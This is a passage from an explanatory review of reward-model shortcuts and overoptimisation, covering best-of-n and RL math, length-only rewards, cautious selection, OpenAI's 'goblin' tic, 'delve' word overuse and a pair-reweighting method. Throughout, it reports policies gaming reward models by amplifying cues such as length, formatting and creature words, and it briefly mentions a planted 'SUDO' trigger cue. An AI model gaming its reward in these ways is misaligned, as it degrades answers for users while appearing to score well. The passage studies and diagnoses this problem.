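Data studies can show where a preference for a cue came from, and interventions on the model's internal representation of the cue can show that the reward depends on it. The evidence for "SUDO" is unusually complete because someone planted the cue and researchers then suppressed its effect inside the model. For cues that arise by accident, the evidence is usually less complete. Zhang and colleagues changed the data and observed the effect, but did not look inside the model. Fein and colleagues worked inside the model without changing the data. As described earlier, lists and jargon were more common in the chosen answers in Skywork's preference data, but this imbalance does not show how the reward models represent them.

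The forum study's penalty for web addresses has evidence of both kinds. A commenter found that in HH-RLHF, "https://" occurred only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a penalty of $\ln(940/199)$, or about 1.55, would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which give a penalty of only 0.33 by the same calculation. Removing the feature for that phrase changed the reward by 1.2 in the example above. The comparison is rough, because that example was extreme and other words also affect the reward, but it suggests that counts alone don't determine how strongly a reward model responds to a phrase.

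The counts and the features together don't show whether the penalty for web addresses is a shortcut. The language models that wrote the answers in HH-RLHF may have invented many of the addresses, in which case people were right to reject them. It would be useful for a reward model to penalise only invented addresses, but one that penalised every "https://" would also mark down correct links to sources. Researchers could test which a model does by putting working and invented links into otherwise identical answers and comparing the rewards with people's choices.

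## What best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning do with a shortcut

A shortcut in a reward model causes harm only when someone uses the rewards. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both make high-reward answers more common, so any cue that raises the reward also becomes more common, whether or not it makes answers better.

### Picking the best of n answers

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain some cue, and the reward model scores every answer with the cue above every answer without it. The selected answer then lacks the cue only if all $n$ candidates lack it, which happens with probability $0.98^n$, so it has the cue with probability $1 - 0.98^n$.

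Most cues add only a small bonus. The table shows how often the selected answer contains the cue, for a cue that always wins and for two weaker ones. It assumes that the rest of the reward is normally distributed and independent of the cue.

| $n$ | Cue always wins | Cue adds 1 standard deviation | Cue adds 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| 64 | 73% | 13% | 6% |
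| 256 | 99% | 19% | 7% |

A weak cue spreads slowly because an answer that has it must still score well on everything else. It still spreads because very high scores are rare without the bonus. If the bonus is one standard deviation, answers that score one standard deviation above the mean have 1.6 times the usual odds of having the cue, and answers that score three above have 12 times the usual odds.

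A shortcut can make the selected answer's quality fall and then rise as the number of candidates grows. With the cue that always wins, and a reward model that otherwise ranks answers perfectly by quality, the selected answer's quality would be 1.30 standard deviations above the policy's average with 16 candidates, 0.90 with 64 and 1.11 with 256. Without the shortcut it would be 1.77, 2.34 and 2.83. Quality falls between 16 and 64 because it becomes more likely that only one candidate has the cue, and the reward model picks that candidate however bad it is. Quality partly recovers at 256 because about five candidates then have the cue, and the reward model picks the best of them.

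This reward model would be 98% accurate on random pairs of the policy's answers. The cue matters only in the 4% of pairs where exactly one answer has it, and the model still ranks half of those correctly. So the model could score nearly perfectly on a benchmark even if selection with 64 candidates lost more than half of the possible improvement. A bonus of one standard deviation does far less damage, lowering quality by only about 0.1 standard deviations at $n = 256$.

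### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

Researchers usually measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original policy. For best-of-n the standard expression is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0 for $n = 1$, 1.84 for 16, 3.17 for 64 and 4.55 for 256. To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. This share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for an ordinary answer and has density $nu^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$. The divergence is the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over selected answers. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ over those answers, the divergence equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

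*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this value is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Deriving it as an exact value assumes that no two candidates tie, which is false if the policy can write the same answer twice. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the value grows without limit as $n$ increases.

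Beirami and colleagues also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 for $n = 16$ and 0.13 for $n = 256$. The expression is therefore accurate for long answers, which almost never repeat, but can be badly wrong for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proved a similar bound under realistic assumptions about the reward and found that the possible gain in reward depends on how often the original policy writes answers with extreme rewards.

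The expression for the divergence doesn't include the reward. Choosing the most accurate of 64 long answers and choosing the one with the most bullet points both give a divergence of about 3.17, so the divergence measures how strongly selection favours high scores but not which qualities produce those scores.

### Why reinforcement learning can go further

Best-of-n can choose only from the answers it has sampled, so it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as probable as it was in the original model. If one answer in 100,000 contains a cue, at most 0.26% of the answers selected from 256 candidates will contain it, even if the reward model always ranks answers with the cue first.

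Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. If the same cue adds 1.5 to the reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the cue rise by a factor of $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million. The cue would then appear in about 97% of answers, other things being equal.

Training approaches this policy gradually. The policy being trained must first write the cue by chance, after which each reward for the cue makes it more common in later batches. Over time the policy can learn to use the cue everywhere, repeat it, or combine it with other cues in answers that the original policy would almost never write. Bold type probably spread this way under iterative DPO in the experiments with planted format biases.

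### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

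The proxy's rewards kept increasing, but the gold rewards rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ isn't the one in the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000.

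Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. With reinforcement learning, it took much more KL divergence than with best-of-n for answers to improve and for them to get worse, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

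Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy's reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger selection would partly favor noise, but it would never lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline comes mostly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write needlessly long answers in other experiments, but they didn't test whether length or any other feature caused the decline here.

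The gold model also limits what the experiment can detect. If the gold model itself gave higher scores to bulleted lists, a policy that learned to overuse them would appear to be improving.

### Later work on overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. But correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

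Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of preference data affects the peak gold reward, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe neatly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

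Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in quality:

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder cannot raise the limit. With $p = 1$, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 raises the part of the limit that depends on the data by only a little over a third.

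This theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent random number. It assumes that answers share no features, so a reward model has nothing to use as a shortcut, yet its predictions fit the experiments well. A gain that levels off is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, since limited data could have the same effect.

Even a fall in quality can have other causes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the selected answer as

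$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers that outscore a share $u$ of the policy's answers. They prove that $V_n$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere. In the example with the 2% cue, $Q$ drops sharply at $u = 0.98$, where the answers with the cue begin.

But $Q$ can also fall because of the way a reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are independent of quality, the result depends on how common very large errors are:

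- With normally distributed errors, quality keeps rising towards the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, which are large somewhat more often, quality levels off.
- With heavier-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to the policy's average, because extreme scores reflect extreme errors and little else.

If the reward model's errors vary most among bad answers, even normally distributed errors can push the quality of the selected answers below average. A shortcut could produce any of these patterns, but so could other faults.

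Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same programming test, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and was 5.9 percentage points lower at $n = 32$. With three others, selection reduced accuracy from the start. The loss was about 17 points each for Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, and about 8 points for Nemotron-340B.

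Overoptimisation therefore seems less universal than the 2022 curves might suggest, at least for up to 32 candidates. A defect that affected only the top 0.1% of answers would influence just 3% of selections from 32 candidates, so the test could easily miss it. Gui and colleagues found that the risk depends on the combination of policy and reward model, and state that their results don't establish a shortcut as the cause.

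In a separate test, a reward model scored solutions to mathematics problems without the problems themselves. Accuracy fell by 6 points between $n = 4$ and $n = 256$. It did not clearly fall when the problem was hidden but the usual chat layout was kept, so the change of layout, rather than the missing problem, may have caused the failure.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested a suspected shortcut by using it as the entire reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three types of task: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). One policy learned from an ordinary reward model. Another received a reward that depended only on the answer's length:

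$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the task. For comparison, the researchers also drew eight answers from the starting model and picked the longest. Language models simulating human judges then compared each method's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with the average token count in brackets.

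| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward produced three quarters of the learned reward's gain on WebGPT and a slightly larger gain than the learned reward on the other two tasks. With 500 test prompts per task, differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. For these models and judges, a learned reward was not clearly better than a token count as a training signal.

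Training on length must also have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote answers just 18 tokens longer than the starting model's, yet it won 56% of the comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

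They also measured how much of the increase in the *learned* reward came from length. They grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after ordinary PPO within each range. Gains within these ranges accounted for only 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. This is direct evidence that optimisation favoured longer answers, although those answers may also have contained more useful information.

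The simulated judges may have had their own preference for long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The reward models also date from 2023. As described earlier, several later reward models have only a weak preference for length, and some penalise padding. Repeating the experiment with a current reward model would show whether length alone still does as well.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

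If high rewards are least reliable for unusual answers, best-of-n might work better with a penalty for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this idea, which they call caution. They trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The predictor learned from answers that the policy had written to training questions, with no labels for whether they were correct. It should therefore predict the representation well for familiar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones. The selection score subtracts its squared error from the reward:

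$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

$T$ is the reward model's representation, $P$ is the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Pessimism is the general term for lowering estimates in proportion to their uncertainty.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model from OpenAssistant. They trained the predictor only on school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$, in per cent.

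| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

With the reward alone, accuracy fell substantially from its peak on all three tests. On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of this fall. Yu and colleagues report improvements of 4.2% over the reward model's peak and 15.5% over its final accuracy, but these are relative figures, and both are calculated from caution's peak accuracy of 82.6%. At $n = 512$, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward alone. They also describe caution's accuracy as rising steadily with $n$, although its average in the table ends 1.5 points below its peak.

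The penalty alone, which picks the most familiar answer, beat the reward alone on every test and beat the combination on the two harder ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers rather than from correcting the reward model's mistakes. The reward model's representation still seems to matter, because accuracy at $n = 512$ on GSM8K was at most 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce a random network's output instead. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than simple ones, apparently because it could predict unfamiliar answers too.

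Yu and colleagues attribute the reward model's failures partly to a preference for verbose answers, citing two examples as evidence. A long, wrong solution to a laundry problem had the highest reward of 1,000 answers but fell to 996th with the penalty. A short, correct solution to a different problem rose from 976th to first. They didn't report whether answers became longer as $n$ increased.

The wrong solution also lacked the required marker before its final answer, and the researchers suggest that this is why it looked unfamiliar. Format could also have affected the overall results. An accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard is far below what guessing would give on its many multiple-choice questions, so some of the selected answers may have failed because the grading program couldn't find a final answer in them. If so, the reward model was favouring answers in the wrong format, which is a different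 shortcut from verbosity.

Caution penalises unfamiliar answers, so it would do little about a cue that the policy already uses often. If half of the policy's answers contained bulleted lists, lists would become familiar to the predictor, and a reward model's bonus for them would remain. Caution could also make a correct but original solution lose to a conventional wrong one.

### Identifying a shortcut as the cause

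To blame a shortcut for a fall in quality, researchers need to know how good the selected answers are and how often they contain the cue. Measurements on a fixed benchmark aren't enough. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that the same correction to the same reward model can improve answers from one starting policy and worsen those from another, even if every benchmark result is identical and the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer. They recommend measuring quality and several surface features on the answers that best-of-n selects or a trained policy produces, with at least two starting policies. Several features are needed because optimisation can switch to a different cue after a correction.

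The measure of quality has to be independent of the reward model. Another reward model or a language model judge may share its bias. Programs that check answers avoid this problem, but they work mainly for mathematics and code, and a strict program may reject a correct answer because of its format. For ordinary chat, people would have to judge the answers, ideally with instructions to rate correctness separately from presentation.

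Researchers can compare how often the cue appears among all the candidates with how often it appears among the selected answers at each $n$. If its frequency among the selected answers grows as fast as in the first column of the table above, that would suggest that answers with the cue nearly always win. Slower growth is harder to interpret, because good answers may contain the cue more often than bad ones. For example, if correct solutions tend to end with a worked check, a reward model that judged only correctness would also select more answers with one.

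Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by removing the cue from every candidate, scoring the same candidates again and repeating the selection. If the newly selected answers are better, the cue caused at least part of the loss. This test is practical for bold type or a stock opening, which a program can delete without changing anything else.

Testing for this effect in reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the policy writes new answers as it learns. Researchers would have to train two policies from the same starting point, one with ordinary rewards and the other with rewards computed on copies of its answers with the cue removed. If the cue became more common only in the first policy's answers, and only those answers got worse, the reward for the cue would be the likely cause.

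## A deployed case: how OpenAI's models came to overuse "goblin"

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the increase to one of the rewards used in the model's reinforcement learning. Most evidence about shortcuts comes from small or public models that researchers set up for the purpose, but in this case a developer found the problem in its own widely used product.

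### From GPT-5.1 to the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include both. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't think this was especially alarming at the time.

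The words became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reported complaints from some users that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that many of the mentions occurred in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In the system prompt for Nerdy, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, OpenAI told the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

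Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Compared with the other 97.5% of responses, the rate of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Even a gap this large could have causes other than a reward. The model was prompted to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users do. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect that something in training was amplifying them.

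### The same task, with and without the word

In reinforcement learning, a policy usually generates several answers to each task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The task needs to be the same because a question about Tolkien might both prompt mentions of goblins and get high rewards for an unrelated reason.

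The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference in reward was positive. Like accuracy, it doesn't measure the size of the difference, which affects how fast a cue spreads through a policy's answers.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16 of them. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would come up positive only about 1.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence if the company checked many rewards and picked the most extreme. With 20 rewards, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 23%. However, the 78-fold gap had already pointed to Nerdy, so OpenAI probably didn't find this result by luck.

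The audit is therefore strong evidence that the reward favoured answers containing these words, but weaker evidence that the words themselves raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI compared answers as the policy wrote them and doesn't report editing any. Scoring counterfactual pairs, identical except that one has "a little goblin in your code" and the other "a little problem in your code", would isolate the effect of the word.

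### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't by itself explain why other users saw goblins. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. Mentions could still be much more common with the prompt after such a rise. In an invented example, they might triple from 60 to 180 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 3 without it.

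Both kinds of answer come from the same network, so a change in its weights can affect both. If training raised the word's raw score by a similar amount everywhere, one would expect proportional growth, because adding $c$ to the raw score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about $e^c$, whether that probability started at one in a hundred or one in a million. But a second reward that favoured creatures under every prompt could have produced the same pattern. Ruling that out would require training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing.

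The habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often take some of these examples from earlier models. Once a policy has learned to write "goblin", some of its answers go into the fine-tuning data, and the next model imitates the word without being rewarded for it. That model then starts reinforcement learning already using "goblin" more often, so any reward for the word has more chances to reinforce it.

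OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The model had evidently learned to overuse a group of words with related meanings rather than a single token, so replacing "goblin" with "troll" would not have removed the cue.

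### What OpenAI changed, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers fell. Based on the figures above, "goblin" would fall by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then got the same kind of answers as everyone else. Mentions fell because OpenAI had stopped using the Nerdy prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the model had unlearned anything.

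For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction covers goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the creatures.

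The model-comparison site Arena provides some outside confirmation that GPT-5.5 had the habit. It plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models, and it did not instruct the models to avoid those words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI gave its explanation, quotes Arena.

The post describes a failed attempt to reproduce the effect. Asked ten times for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence against an explanation based on human feedback. But the habit was to use creatures as metaphors, and a request to name a creature doesn't call for a metaphor. Scores for isolated words don't capture metaphorical use either. One reader replied that, after they had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense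 of humour and said the goblins were welcome, it mentioned goblins in every other turn of the conversation.

OpenAI's later advice to developers suggests that creatures are no longer a main concern, although other stock phrases are. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may repeat phrases across sessions. It includes a prompt telling the model to avoid "delve", "foster", "leverage" and several other expressions, none of which are creatures. This is consistent with a successful repair, but it doesn't measure how often the model still mentions creatures.

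Independent measurements are also scarce. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They recommend measuring both the share of responses that contain a phrase and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. The second measure would exclude relevant uses, such as a goblin in an answer about Tolkien.

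### What the audit leaves open

OpenAI investigated its own product and published neither the answers nor the rewards, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. It also made several changes at once, so if later models mention fewer goblins, the drop could come from removing the reward, filtering the data, or both.

The post doesn't describe how the Nerdy reward worked. It could have been a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, in which case those people may have enjoyed the goblins. It could also have been a language model that judged answers against a description of the personality, and that model could have treated creatures as a sign of playfulness without any person preferring them. The overuse of "goblin" therefore isn't evidence that human raters like the word.

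The reward may not even have been wrong about individual answers. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a whimsical metaphor suits a playful personality. Users minded the repetition. A reward model normally scores one answer at a time, so it can't penalize a metaphor for recurring across conversations. Even if it scored every answer as users would, training on those scores could still produce a model that users find tiresome.

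### "Delve" and its rival explanations

Researchers outside the companies had already studied a similar problem with "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024 in biomedical abstracts on PubMed. Juzek and Ward looked for words that had spiked without an obvious reason such as a new disease, and kept those that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. This left 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores".

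They then considered why a language model would overuse these words. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that they are common in its training data. The researchers also checked a collection of texts in different varieties of English and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common, although the samples were small. This weakens the popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the people who rate answers, many of whom live in countries such as Nigeria.

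To test for effects of the model's design, they compared two versions of Llama 2, one with only its initial training and one with fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how unpredictable each version found human abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, where a lower number means more predictable:

| | Human abstracts | GPT-3.5 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

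GPT-3.5's text was more predictable only for the chat version. Since the two versions have the same architecture, this suggests that later training caused the difference. The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF, and GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in much more than the 21 words.

The researchers also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of GPT-3.5 abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. By 2024 many of them may have recognized "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show what raters thought when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Forcing particular words into an abstract may also have made it worse.

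### Do raters prefer the words?

Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each write the rest. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often as the base version and "nuanced" over 80 times as often. Some of these ratios rest on very little data. For example, the base version used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. But the tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the humans who wrote the abstracts.

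The tuned version of Llama 3 went through both instruction tuning and training on human preferences with DPO. Juzek and Ward don't consider instruction tuning as a cause because nobody has shown that it makes models overuse words. The goblin case is a reason for more caution, because fine-tuning on model-written answers can by itself pass on a verbal habit.

For the second step, they had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any that contained "delve" or any of the 20 other words from their earlier study, because raters might recognise them. They scored each remaining version by how much more the tuned model used that version's words than the base model did, then picked 30 pairs with similar lengths and very different scores. The 400 raters were mostly in Africa, where AI companies often recruit such workers. After they excluded ratings for inattention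 and speed, 4,039 remained.

Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives an estimate of 0.524 with a $z$ value of 33.2, but this tests the estimate against zero rather than the 0.5 expected from random choice. The implied standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, short of the usual significance threshold of about 2.

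Even a preference this small, if real, could make the wordier style conspicuously more common, but only if training allows the policy to move far from the reference model. Under Bradley–Terry, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6, and with $\beta = 0.03$ by about 25. This calculation assumes that the reward matches the raters' preference exactly, but a reward model could exaggerate it.

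The results varied by word. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. They may have recognised "nuanced" as a chatbot word, as seems to have happened with "delve". The experiment left out "delve", so it can't directly explain the best-known case.

Juzek and Ward suggest several possible reasons why raters might favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may be speeding up an ordinary change in the language. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text may take scholarly-sounding words as a sign of quality. In that case the shortcut would start with the raters, and even a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would have it.

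Neither study scored its abstracts with a reward model, which would have tested the link between the raters' choices and what a policy learns. Later work has extended the explanation but has not tested that link. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines why language models overuse emphatic self-correction, as in "It's not X, it's Y". It names human feedback as probably the decisive cause, with advertising copy and motivational writing in the training data also contributing. But it acknowledges inferring this from research on single words, and it compares tuned models only with people, not with a base model, so its measurements can't show when the overuse began.

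## Attempts to remove shortcuts, and what they reveal

If a cue misleads a reward model, reducing the cue's influence should improve more than the measurement of that cue. For example, the model might be more accurate on unfamiliar data, or a policy trained with it might write better answers. Such an improvement is evidence that the cue was harmful, but a lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the cue may have been useful or the repair may have damaged something else.

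Null-space projection, cautious best-of-n selection and retraining on counterfactual pairs gave mixed results on this test. The methods below instead change how a reward model learns from its preference pairs.

### Less weight for pairs that depend on surface cues

*DynaCF* starts from the idea that a preference pair teaches a shortcut only if the reward model currently needs the cue to rank that pair. Let $m$ be the margin, $r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$. Simple rules rewrite the chosen answer to neutralise features such as formatting or stock phrases, and leave the prompt and the rejected answer alone. In mathematics and code, a check ensures that the numbers survive. If there are $K$ rewrites and $m_k$ is the margin after the $k$-th, the pair's sensitivity is

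$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The first term is the average shift in the margin. The second is a constant $\mu$ times the share of rewrites that score below the rejected answer. Training then multiplies the pair's Bradley–Terry loss by $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$.

Suppose the margin is 0.8 and falls to 0.3 when a rewrite removes the bold type. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much as usual. The method recalculates sensitivity throughout training, so a pair can regain its weight if the model stops relying on the cue.

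The experiments used Qwen3 base models and HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, whose Hard comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one written in a fuller style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| 4 billion parameters, reweighted | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
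| 8 billion parameters, reweighted | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

Hard and Normal accuracy rose, while Easy accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. So the models didn't simply switch to favouring plain answers, which is what happened when *Patterning in Practice* corrected for length alone. But Easy accuracy is still 36 to 41 points above Hard accuracy, so most of the dependence on style remains. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one only 0.1.

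Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered Hard accuracy to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Recalculating them frequently gave the best results. *DynaCF* takes this as evidence that a pair's risk depends on the current state of the model. That is plausible, but a reward model's scores mean little before training, so those early weights may have been close to random.

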